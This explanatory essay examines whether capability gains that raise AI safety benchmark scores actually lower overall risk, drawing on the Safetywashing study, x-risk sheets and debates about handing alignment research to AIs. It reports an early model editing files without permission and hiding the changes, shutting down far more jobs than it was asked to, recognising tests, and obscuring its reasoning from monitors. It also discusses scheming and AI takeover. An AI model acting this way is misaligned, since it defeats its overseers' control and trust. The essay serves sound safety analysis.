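# Safety via capabilities: when capability gains that improve safety scores fail to reduce overall risk

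## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Safety via capabilities is the practice of promoting, as safety work, research that makes AI systems more capable, on the grounds that it raises scores on safety tests or seems useful for safety. The phrase comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI safety tests from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and several universities. In the discussion section, Ren and colleagues write that some researchers choose problems by asking what would be useful for safety, without asking whether the work improves the balance between safety and capability. These researchers can end up promoting capability research that "happens to improve some safety benchmark scores" without reducing overall risk, the total expected harm from AI.

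Ren and colleagues aim this criticism at alignment theory, by which they mean a tradition that starts from a high-level danger and reasons backwards, mostly in words, to a research problem that somebody can work on today. An argument in this style might start from the premise that people will not be able to check the work of machines smarter than they are. AI assistants could help them check, and assistants that reason better will help more, so research on reasoning is safety research. Each step sounds reasonable, but the argument leaves out how much the same research would help with everything else a better reasoner can do.

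That is a charge of carelessness and doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Ren and colleagues also accept that speculation about AI risk helps people spot possible failures early, and they object mainly to long chains of verbal deduction about how trained systems will behave. Their conclusion is harsher, calling alignment theory as a whole "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. These two positions are hard to reconcile, but the complaint about safety via capabilities requires only the milder one.

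The intended strength of the complaint is also a little unclear. Taken literally, the passage denies that this kind of research reduces overall risk at all. A few paragraphs later, Ren and colleagues state flatly in a heading that increasing capabilities does not improve safety, but below it they argue for something weaker. They say that capability gains improve some safety properties, such as truthfulness, but also increase the danger of weapons and catastrophic misuse, so AI "does not necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable". Their evidence can support only the weaker version. They mainly correlated safety scores with general capability across dozens of models, which can show that a score mostly tracks general ability but not how the total amount of harm changes.

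Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in a short post of the same name on the forum LessWrong. It described people misleadingly presenting their projects as more helpful to alignment than they are. One commenter remembered hearing the word in AI ethics circles in 2018. Ren and colleagues, who use the word in their title, extend it to any capability gain that passes for a safety advance, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

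### Capability, propensity and three kinds of risk

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as reasoning, coding or recalling facts, whatever people use it for. A propensity is something it tends to do. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for 28 propensities, including the tendency to answer like an expert without the necessary information. A tax assistant may be able to write "I don't know" and still invent a deduction. Teaching it more tax law will reduce the number of questions it can't answer, but may not make it less likely to bluff on the rest.

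Capabilities and propensities also need different statistical models. In the usual model of a capability, each task has a difficulty, and a system tends to succeed once its ability exceeds that difficulty, so more ability is always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a 2026 paper by Romero and colleagues, introduced a model of propensity with two limits. Each test item has a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3, and the system should succeed when its propensity falls between them. A financial adviser, for example, can fail its clients by being reckless or by being too risk-averse to recommend anything. The researchers compared systems with similar capabilities and found that differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. They had produced many of those differences in propensity simply by changing the instructions in the prompt, which suggests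 that a propensity can depend only loosely on capability.

A safety benchmark is a fixed test whose score is meant to measure a safety property, such as honesty or refusal of harmful requests. Some test what a model knows, and others test how it tends to behave. Among the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined, ETHICS checks whether a model recognises the moral considerations in everyday situations, while a sycophancy test checks how often a model repeats the answer its user wants to hear. They think this distinction may explain why some scores follow general capability and others don't, but they warn against relying on it for any particular benchmark without measuring.

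These tests are supposed to help prevent three kinds of harm. An accident is a failure nobody wanted, as when a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a children's medicine. Misuse is harm from people who use the system for harmful ends, as when a swindler has it write a convincing message from a victim's bank. Loss of control is harm from systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that the developers cannot stop. There is no everyday example of full loss of control, but there are smaller incidents that resemble it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported one in the system card (a document describing a model and its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier version of the model had found a way to edit files without permission, and had then kept its changes out of the file history.

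The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies the risks differently, grouping accidents and loss of control under "malfunctions" and adding a category for systemic effects such as job losses. Here it helps to keep accidents and loss of control separate, because capability affects them differently. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes on a given task. But it can also work longer without supervision and find more ways around a barrier, so if it has a bad tendency, it can do more harm. It is also more useful to people who want to misuse it, such as swindlers.

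### The four links

Suppose somebody defends a piece of capability research as safety work because it raises safety scores. Four things have to be true for the defence to succeed:

1. Capability raises the score.
2. The score measures the safety property that it names.
3. The property holds outside the test.
4. The gain outweighs the extra danger, the wider use and the faster pace that come with capability.

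If any one of these conditions is false, the defence fails. A defender who points to usefulness instead of a test score must argue directly that the research will help, and must still address the last condition.

Capability gains often do raise safety scores. Ren and colleagues found this for many of the scores they studied, and it worries them. There were exceptions, such as sycophancy, which was worse in the more capable chat models in their sample. Where a score does rise with capability, this helps the defender's case less than it seems to, because developers are already pursuing capability for commercial reasons and the score would probably have risen without anyone calling the work safety research. Ren and colleagues want safety research to produce differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety properties beyond what general capability growth brings. They advise researchers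 to work on the problems that will persist as models scale and leave the rest to scaling. This is a good argument about where to spend scarce effort, but it assumes that the safety property does improve with capability.

A benchmark's name can also misdescribe what it measures. Ren and colleagues borrow a term from psychology, the jangle fallacy, for the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different labels. If a "truthfulness" test mostly checks whether a model knows the facts, then a higher score mostly reflects greater knowledge, and a model that knows the truth can still lie. Knowledge does help, since a model that can't tell when a joke is cruel will have trouble avoiding cruel jokes. But it is only a precondition for the safety property the benchmark is named after.

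Safety tests may also fail to predict risk in real use. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that most current safety assessments are questionnaire-style tests built for language models, and that agents, which take actions with tools over many steps, need to be assessed differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, and adds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. Anthropic ran into both problems with Claude Mythos Preview. Its automated audits had trouble imitating long working sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour appeared, so Anthropic did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let its own staff use them. In about 29% of transcripts from the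 main behavioural test suite, its researchers also found signs in the model's internal activity that it was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thought this rate low enough to leave its picture of the model reasonably complete. Readers may be less confident, because the tests poorly covered the sessions where the worst behaviour appeared.

### A better property and a lower risk

Suppose that greater capability raises a safety score, that the score measures the property it is meant to measure, and that the property holds outside the test. The defender has then shown that the research improves a safety property, but not that it lowers overall risk. People often move from the first claim to the second without noticing. For example, a model that becomes more accurate about medicine and chemistry gives fewer wrong answers to patients who ask about their tablets, but it also gives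 better help to someone planning a poisoning. The model's greater truthfulness therefore doesn't settle whether it makes the world safer.

The harm from any one kind of failure is roughly the number of times people use the system, multiplied by the chance of failure each time, multiplied by the damage each failure does. A safety benchmark at best estimates the chance of failure, but capability also affects the other two factors. If a better model fails half as often and people then trust it with three times as many tasks, the number of failures rises by 50%. The harm rises further if the new tasks are more dangerous than the old ones.

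Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest real case, because Anthropic considered it both the best-aligned model it had released and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic said it was the best aligned by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. To explain how the risk could still be greater, Anthropic compares the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, so the added danger can outweigh the added care.

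Anthropic gives three reasons why the same holds for models. A more capable model does more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding. It often solves problems in ways ordinary users find hard to follow, so casual supervision catches less. And because it usually does well, people give it more freedom and watch it less. One incident partly illustrates all three reasons. A researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job anyone in the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

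Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low later that year, in a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

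This case rests on one company's judgement, with no calculation that an outsider could repeat. The *Alignment Risk Update* covers harm that a model causes by acting on its own and leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, so its "overall" risk is narrower than the overall risk in Ren and colleagues' argument. On misuse, Anthropic reported that attempts to get harmful help from the model succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor. It also believed that the model's value to people defending computer systems justified the remaining danger. The case shows, at least in the opinion of the people who know the model best, that a model can improve on nearly every safety measure while one important kind of risk goes up, but it doesn't show that total risk went up.

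Systems can come into wider use without anyone being reckless. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system starts doing useful things, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge before it is trustworthy. On this view, the risky systems are the partly aligned ones, and improving a system's safety score may turn it into one of them. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes a related point for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, drawing on the history of safety engineering. He argues that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm comes from how software interacts with people, other systems and its surroundings.

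The effect on the pace of AI development is harder to determine. Useful models bring in revenue that funds the next model sooner, which leaves less time for everyone who has to prepare for it. Safety research can have the same effect through its capability externalities, the general capability gains it also produces.

But capability also helps defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Such tools can also help attackers find flaws, and the report leaves open which side will gain more. Even if a safety score is misleading and the argument based on it fails, the same research might still lower risk in another way, for instance by helping people patch their software before criminals exploit it.

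Showing that capability gains *need not* lower overall risk only requires finding cases where a link breaks. Showing that they *do not* lower it, or that they do, requires weighing the benefits against the dangers. No single method can settle all of this. Comparisons across many models can show whether scores rise with capability, and they give some hints about what the scores measure. Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate the effect of capability from that of the safety training that usually comes with it. The best evidence about whether the property holds outside the test is what happens after release. Weighing the benefits against the dangers draws on formal models, which can show under what conditions a safer system raises total harm, and on the record of misuse and incidents, which gives some idea of whether those conditions hold.

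## The argument from usefulness for safety, and how it can fail

A defender of capability research doesn't need a test score to call it safety work. They can argue that safety will require some ability, so research on that ability is safety research. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI systems will be dangerous unless people can achieve some goal, such as checking the systems' work.
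2. People can't achieve that goal without X.
3. This research brings X closer.
4. Therefore this research is safety work, and doing it lowers overall risk.

All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The defender also has to show that X would not have arrived in time anyway, and that the other things X makes possible won't do more harm than X prevents. People often leave both assumptions unstated.

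### Oversight and truthfulness

Scalable oversight means supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Suppose an AI system writes a bank's payment software. No human team can read a million lines of code closely enough to rule out a hidden back door, so the bank needs help from other AI systems. Research on reasoning, or on the feedback models learn to reason from, would improve that help and so looks like safety research. Ren and colleagues present the argument by asking how anyone could supervise a superhuman system without scalable oversight.

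They list that question under "dubious intuitive arguments" and counter it with the view that scalable oversight is really late-stage capability research. A developer can improve a weaker model with ratings from ordinary people. Once the model does better than those people, their ratings stop helping, and the developer needs better feedback to make the model more capable. A method that supplies this feedback removes an obstacle to both safety and capability. The usual experiments do little to separate the two, because researchers often test oversight methods on hard exam questions, such as GPQA, a graduate-level test in biology, physics and chemistry, and look for more correct answers.

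This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it doesn't show that the goal is meaningless. Researchers could test an assistant on code in which another system has deliberately hidden a flaw, and success would show something that a higher exam score does not. Ren and colleagues also list an argument against the premise of necessity, which is that other tools, such as lie detectors for AI systems or programs that spot vulnerabilities in code, could do much of the job. That argument is less convincing, because a program that finds subtle flaws in code no human can follow is already overseeing a superhuman system.

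The argument for truthfulness has the same form. People will rely on AI statements they can't check, so those statements need to be true. A model that knows more makes fewer false statements, so giving models more knowledge seems to be safety research. But *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A birdwatching app that mistakes a kite for a buzzard is inaccurate. If it gives 95% confidence to answers that are right half the time, it is badly calibrated. If it recognises the kite but answers "golden eagle" because its user is hoping for one, it is dishonest. Better bird recognition will correct the misidentification but may not stop the app from telling users what they want to hear. The argument starts from a concern about deception but ends up supporting work on accuracy, which every developer is already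 doing.

### The case for combining safety and capability work

The simplest defence is that more capable systems make fewer mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika grant this, although they want safety researchers to avoid work on general capabilities. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause unforeseen damage, and one that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible steps. This defence also applies to systems people already use. But it covers only accidents, not misuse or loss of control.

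In a more ambitious defence, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to study frontier models, the most capable in existence. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Examples are debate, in which models argue against each other, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. If large models prove very dangerous, Anthropic expects compelling evidence of this to come only from work on large models.

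Anthropic acknowledges "a difficult trade-off". Safety research could speed up the release of dangerous systems, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying outdated ones. *The Checklist*, a plan for succeeding at AI safety written from inside Anthropic, lists a shortage of computing power, a botched training run and a missed breakthrough as threats to the company's safety work, because each could cause it to fall behind. By that reasoning, almost anything that keeps Anthropic competitive helps safety, so the argument seems too broad.

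OpenAI went further in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it set out to find safety methods that "become more effective as models become more capable". It had already used AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws in a model's answers, and its o1 model's reasoning ability to improve that model's own alignment. It hoped to learn how to optimise safety and capability "under a unified objective". But it conceded that intelligence alone does not guarantee good results, and that nobody had yet proved that greater intelligence could align a superintelligence.

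The same OpenAI statement complicates Ren and colleagues' account of where safety via capabilities comes from. They blame alignment theory, in which people often reason backwards from imagined disasters. OpenAI also rejects that approach and says it prefers to learn step by step from each system it releases. Evidently, people can come to merge safety and capability research without much theory.

By September 2026, OpenAI could support this argument with its own record. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki thinks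 the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defence against other AI. Such models could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, made a more general defence in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that the alternative seems to be a community of alignment researchers who deliberately avoid any problem whose solution would make AI useful, and who may avoid engineering altogether. They would be badly prepared to put later safety proposals into practice, even proposals that looked nothing like RLHF. He does not think that RLHF research is automatically good,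 however, and he rejects a "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment.

The argument from usefulness is strong because many of the faults that worry safety researchers also annoy customers. An assistant that misreads instructions or invents sources is both a worse product and less safe. A ban on improving the product would prevent researchers from fixing the faults that are easiest to observe.

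These defences justify different things, however. Anthropic's case for studying frontier models justifies having access to them, which doesn't require making the next model stronger. Christiano's argument supports tolerating a capability gain as a side effect of work on a real alignment problem. Only the arguments about mistakes and about defence support making models more capable for its own sake. A laboratory that does all of this can easily use the better arguments to hide the weakness of the others.

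Anthropic took some steps to limit the side effects. It generally does not publish its capability research, and it used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before releasing any version. These are real sacrifices for a company, but they depend on its continued willingness to make them. Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive largely for this reason. In published notes, he wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist.

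### Where the argument goes wrong

An ability can be necessary for safety without being a good thing for safety researchers to work on. Hospitals need electricity to keep patients alive, but a medical charity wouldn't build a power station in a city that already has plenty of electricity. Hendrycks and Mazeika think the same applies to general capability, because advancing it is "obviously not neglected". They advise safety researchers to let the rest of the field build new abilities and then use them.

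The best reply to the argument that the market will supply these abilities anyway is that it may supply them too late. Pachocki describes a "narrow window" in which people can use the best available models to secure critical systems. If defenders need an ability this year, getting it from the market in three years doesn't meet that need. The market argument also makes the safety researcher's work look only wasteful, not harmful, because if an advance was coming anyway, helping it along added little danger as well as little safety.

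A more serious mistake is to count a benefit and leave out the harm that comes with it. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, was a real safety benefit made possible by better reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models worked through problems in words, and OpenAI tried to reward only the results, so that training gave the models no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in their reasoning. But by September 2026 Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this tool was "progressively diminishing". The models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even when they wrote no reasoning down. They also mixed their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers often have to supervise.

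Someone who called reasoning research safety work because of this tool would have been right about the tool but missed that further progress would both weaken it and help models break into computer systems, where Pachocki now considers them close to superhuman. The overall effect of RLHF is also disputed. One commenter on Christiano's post credited ChatGPT's success mostly to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment.

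Sometimes the argument depends on a distinction that makes no difference to what a model learns. People who defend alignment research often separate capability from "aimability", meaning how readily people can direct a system towards a chosen goal. The two are conceptually distinct, just as a fast car may have poor steering, but developers commonly train for aimability by showing people two answers and asking which is better. People tend to choose the one with the correct facts and working code, so the training rewards ability along with obedience. Ren and colleagues found that common tests of alignment with human preferences largely track general capability, and concluded that many of the distinctions people draw here are "distinctions without a difference".

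This finding covers only those tests, so it doesn't show that aimability is imaginary, and a better dataset might capture it. Researchers can check a dataset by looking for training examples that one goal would reward and the other would not. To separate honesty from accuracy, for example, they might look for questions where the model knows the answer but the user plainly wants to hear something else. If a dataset has no such examples, it makes little difference which of the two goals the researchers name their project after.

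An argument also becomes less likely to hold with each uncertain claim it depends on. If a safety benefit depends on five claims, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each is 80% likely instead, the probability falls to about 33%, so the benefit probably won't occur even though each claim is likely to be true. The capability gain doesn't depend on all five claims. If a new method makes models reason better, their capabilities increase as soon as the method works, whether or not anybody uses it for oversight.

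Indirect benefits can still matter despite this calculation. A one-in-three chance of preventing a catastrophe would be very valuable, and a benefit may also come about in more than one way. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring a direct link between each piece of research and the failure it prevents, because accidents in complex systems have many diffuse causes, including poor monitoring and a weak safety culture. Still, it is a mistake to treat a benefit as certain when it depends on several doubtful steps.

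### Capability externalities and the risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure the side effects of safety work. They use "general capability" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A researcher trying to raise model A's score on some safety measure might produce model B, which scores higher with the same general capability, or model C, which scores higher and is also more capable in general. The extra capability in model C is a capability externality. They consider model C's effect on overall safety less clear than model B's, because greater capability can either prevent harm or cause it.

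Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, not just the safety score. This means reporting how much a method raises the safety measure and how much it changes some indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. One example is anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve detection without substantially raising accuracy.

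To encourage this kind of accounting, they drew up an "x-risk sheet", a 15-item questionnaire for researchers to complete about their own paper. Six items concern the balance between safety and capability. In one, researchers describe a way the work might hasten general capabilities or existential risks. Another is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the same skill in people, which would suggest that the research is really about general intelligence. Item 14, titled "Safety via Capabilities", is whether the work advances safety along with, or as a consequence of, advancing other capabilities. A tick counts as evidence against the work, but not as conclusive evidence. The title shows that the phrase is at least two years older than Ren and colleagues' study, which Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote.

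The sheet judges one paper at a time. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of forum posts, Hendrycks and a co-author applied the same idea to whole research areas. They usually did not reject an area outright, but looked for a narrower version of it that had fewer side effects:

| Area | Version with small side effects | Version with larger side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Getting a model to assert only what it holds to be true | Making its answers more accurate |
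| Human values | Teaching a model about wellbeing, impartiality and similar values | Teaching it which summaries users like best |
| Robustness to attack | Defending image classifiers against altered pictures | Using trick examples written by people for text models |
| Transparency | Explaining what happens inside a model | Studying how capability grows with scale |
| Moral philosophy by AI | Applying existing abilities to moral questions | Building better general researchers |

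Their best choice is probably to focus on honesty rather than truthfulness. This keeps the part of the goal that concerns deception and drops the part that companies pursue anyway. Honesty is also plausibly connected to loss of control, since a system that can't lie about its plans would be less able to carry out a plan its developers would stop.

### Objections to the sorting

Much of this sorting rests on verbal argument. Hendrycks and his co-author give reasons why each area should have few side effects, and list criticisms of each, but they mostly do not measure the effects. Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks and his co-author, later described the 2022 guide as "a philosophical discussion with narrow empirical analysis". Their warning against relying on untested distinctions also applies to this sorting.

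The answers on a risk sheet depend heavily on who fills it in. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed one for *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of text adventure games they had helped create to measure whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had made a popular software library generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged on the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but left the relevant box blank, explaining that the change was minor and other tools offered similar speed. They were probably right, but a laboratory whose work had a much larger side effect could give the same explanation.

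The preferred version of an area can also have side effects. Hendrycks and his co-author note that lie detection might uncover hidden knowledge in a model, which someone could use to get more advanced behaviour out of it. An assistant that stops presenting guesses as facts is also easier to sell, even if it has no new knowledge, so companies may use it in more places, an effect that an ImageNet score does not measure.

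A safety method that reduces capability may go unused. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately altered inputs, made image classifiers less accurate and more expensive to train. Hendrycks and Mazeika count the method as improving the balance between safety and capability, but they also note in their sheet that most real-world image classifiers don't use it for these reasons. A defence doesn't protect many people if hardly anybody adopts it, so safety research may be more effective when it is also useful to developers.

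Ranking projects by their ratio of safety to capability, a phrase Hendrycks and Mazeika use loosely for the balance they want, can also mislead. Suppose one project yields 10 units of safety and 2 of capability, while another yields 1 unit of safety and 0.1 of capability. The small project has the better ratio, 10 to 1 against 5 to 1. But the large project does more good overall unless a unit of capability does nearly five times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. A research area can easily be worth pursuing despite its capability side effects, and a rule that forbade it would lose most of the available safety.

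Hendrycks and Mazeika can reply that nobody knows these quantities, and that researchers under commercial pressure will tend to guess in their own favour. A rule against advancing general capability is cruder, but it leaves less room for such guesses. They also think safety research would lose little under this rule, because researchers can make progress on important and neglected problems, such as honesty and the detection of hidden behaviour in models, without advancing capability. That depends partly on whether Anthropic is right that the most serious problems may appear only in near-human-level systems. If it is, some of the most important safety work will require somebody to build more capable models first.

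## Should AI be made better at alignment research?

Some safety researchers now want to speed up only the capabilities that alignment research needs most and that companies seem likely to neglect. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of it is programming and running experiments, which models already do well, but some of it is closer to philosophy. For example, a researcher may have to judge whether a system's good behaviour today is evidence about how it will behave once it is much smarter than its overseers, and no experiment can settle that yet. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that success at alignment may require a lot of "conceptual research", which is hard to evaluate through experiments or formal methods.

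Models tend to be worse at this kind of work. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training that depends on abundant data and reliable feedback. The group, from the safety organisation Redwood Research and Anthropic, wants to improve models selectively at tasks such as reasoning about how to govern and align AI. Once AI can do this work as well as human experts, it may produce far more of it than people do unaided, so it matters a great deal whether AI reaches that level before or after it becomes very dangerous.

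### The case for an early handoff

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a developer that is short of time and leaves virtually all safety research, strategic decisions and work on successor systems to its AIs, a step known as deference or handoff. They think this poses huge risks and would much prefer to gain more time. But if that isn't possible, they think a handoff is probably the best option left.

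They want the developer to hand off when its AIs are only just capable enough. A more capable system is harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming, which means hiding its real goals until it can act on them. This matters because, after a full handoff, people would have no reliable way to stop the AIs if they turned out to be badly misaligned. The less capable AIs could still get a lot done, since systems no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast.

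The first AIs don't have to be perfect, because they might make their successors better aligned and wiser, and those successors might do the same. Greenblatt and Stastny call this a "Basin of Good Deference" and are fairly confident that something like it exists, though it may be hard to reach. To stay in it, the AIs would have to put extra effort into alignment and judgement beyond their work on capability, and this could be anywhere from negligible to ten times the capability effort. If the handoff starts well, Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively put the chance of success above 90% with only a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as one month. They mostly assume that scheming has been dealt with separately.

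To hand alignment research over to AIs successfully, a developer needs AIs that are both skilled and well behaved. They must anticipate safety problems, make strategic choices with little feedback and do conceptual work that people can't easily check. If these abilities lag behind programming ability, the developer has to keep training bigger models until the abilities catch up, and by then the models will also be better at deception and hacking. If somebody improves the lagging abilities early, the developer can hand the research over to a weaker, safer model.

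Sympathisers have drawn this argument as a diagram with rough estimates. In their scenario, a fairly responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors. A rival may be three months from building AI that can rapidly improve itself, and preparing for that safely might take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress at the ordinary pace. The company would therefore need to do conceptual work 100 to 500 times as fast as normal. AIs might think 50 times as fast as people. Replacing 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 AI ones might add a factor of 10 to 20, and working round the clock another factor of three. Together, these factors would make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times as fast, at least three times the speed required, which leaves a considerable margin for error.

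But that speed-up disappears if people have to check everything. The sympathisers guess that good oversight methods might allow a tenfold speed-up, but not a hundredfold. More oversight therefore lowers the risk of losing control but raises the risk that the company won't deal with outside dangers in time. With a stronger model, the company can get more work done per day, but training it uses up the lead and probably makes scheming more likely. A company that waits too long can get stuck, because it needs a stronger model to finish in the time left, and training that model leaves even less time. Better conceptual reasoning at the same level of general capability would ease these trade-offs.

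The numbers are guesses, and the estimate of 25 to 125 years is the least reliable, since nobody knows how much intellectual progress alignment requires. The conclusion also depends on what the company does with the improvement. If it hands off on a fixed date regardless of what its models can do, better conceptual reasoning won't lead it to hand off to a weaker model, and may make a scheming model more competent. If it never hands off, human checkers will still limit the pace, so the improvement will add risk but not much useful work. And if an early handoff goes wrong, the company will have given up months in which a rival might have stumbled or governments might have stepped in.

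### Strategic advice and a pause

Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* suggests a different use for selective improvement, which is to make AIs better at strategy. AIs with enough strategic competence might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better and better AIs, is too dangerous to attempt yet. They could then persuade people to pause it and help arrange the pause. Dai had earlier hoped to make AIs better philosophers, but fears this may be too hard. Strategy, like philosophy, provides little feedback, but its aims are clearer, and it builds on simpler kinds of planning that are easier to train.

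Dai thinks this is more promising than AIs refusing to do capability research. A company could treat a refusal as a fault and train it away, but many people would want good strategic advice from an AI, including people with the power to slow AI development.

But Dai warns that the approach could backfire if the AIs are misaligned, because being better at strategy would help them take over. Critics add that the leading companies will have the most computing power and the best models, so they will have the advantage in any lobbying contest. Most of them probably won't be lobbying for a pause. Defenders reply that researchers should improve AIs' ability to assess whether a pause is needed, not their ability to argue for one, because honest assessment helps whichever side is right. That seems a better goal. Still, better advice will help only if powerful people take it. As one reader told Dai,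 plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is unwise, but they lack the ability to coordinate the world.

### Shared weaknesses and lost time

Critics of selective acceleration doubt that AI can be made much better at alignment research without also speeding up AI research in general. They think the same weaknesses hold back both: models have poor judgement, reason badly about messy conceptual problems and become unreliable when there is no right answer to check against. For example, a laboratory trying to build a better kind of memory for its models may have twenty vague ideas and enough computing power to test two. A model that could pick the right two would be valuable even to people with no interest in safety. Fixing these weaknesses would therefore also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

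Faster AI progress leaves less time for every other safety project, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method or developing ways to verify how countries use their computing power. Better AI may help these projects much less than it helps a laboratory. For example, a campaigner who gets a better model sooner still has to wait for the legislature to hold its hearing.

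Suppose that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. A large staff can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. The research then takes at least 25 years, however many people work on it. A project that contributes hundreds of person-years to the parallel work but brings dangerous AI one year closer might do more harm than good, because it leaves one year less for the sequential work. When alignment research is limited by time rather than staff, a project can help alignment more than it helps capabilities and still be harmful overall.

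Defenders reply that this calculation leaves out AI labour. Selective acceleration would put more and better AI researchers to work on safety before the point of no return. These AI researchers might also shorten the slow part, because an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could, in principle, do 25 years of thinking in six months. This reply is good where the slow work is thinking, but much weaker where it depends on long experiments or on persuading a government.

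Critics also suspect that a lack of trust will limit a handoff more than a lack of skill. Models still flatter their users and depart from their developers' stated principles, and developers don't know how to prevent this reliably. A model could be excellent at alignment research and still be useless for a handoff if nobody could trust it to do its best. The skill may come with general progress anyway. On this view, researchers who want a safe handoff would do at least as well by working on alignment directly, for example by stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test.

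Defenders answer that current models are aligned well enough that making them better at research also makes them more helpful. They point out that Claude Opus 5.5 is much more useful for experimental alignment research than Opus 4.1. Such models could also speed up the direct work that critics prefer. This answer is convincing while people can still check what the models produce. Once people hand the research over to models entirely, they largely stop checking it, so the experience with Opus 5.5 is much less reassuring about that stage.

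### Redundancy and opportunity cost

Defenders also think that outsiders can hardly speed up general AI progress. Companies already spend billions on making models better at programming and AI research, so a handful of people at a nonprofit will add very little. By one rough estimate, if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. On this argument, the main reason for safety researchers to avoid general capability work is that it would happen anyway, and they could spend their time on something that companies neglect.

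Conceptual reasoning looks neglected because philosophy lacks the checkable rewards that drive progress in mathematics and coding. In those fields, a model can attempt a problem an enormous number of times, a computer can check each attempt, and training can reinforce the successful ones. Even a one-in-a-billion success is useful because the checker will detect it. If a model wrote a billion essays on free will, one might contain a brilliant new idea, but an AI grader could easily give a higher score to an essay that only sounds brilliant.

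The same difference is one reason to worry less that companies will copy whatever techniques safety researchers develop. If a technique relies on imperfect AI graders because nothing better is available, a company has little reason to use it for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But some AI research can't be checked this way. After choosing a research direction, researchers can wait months for any result, and a technique that improved their judgement under that uncertainty would be worth copying.

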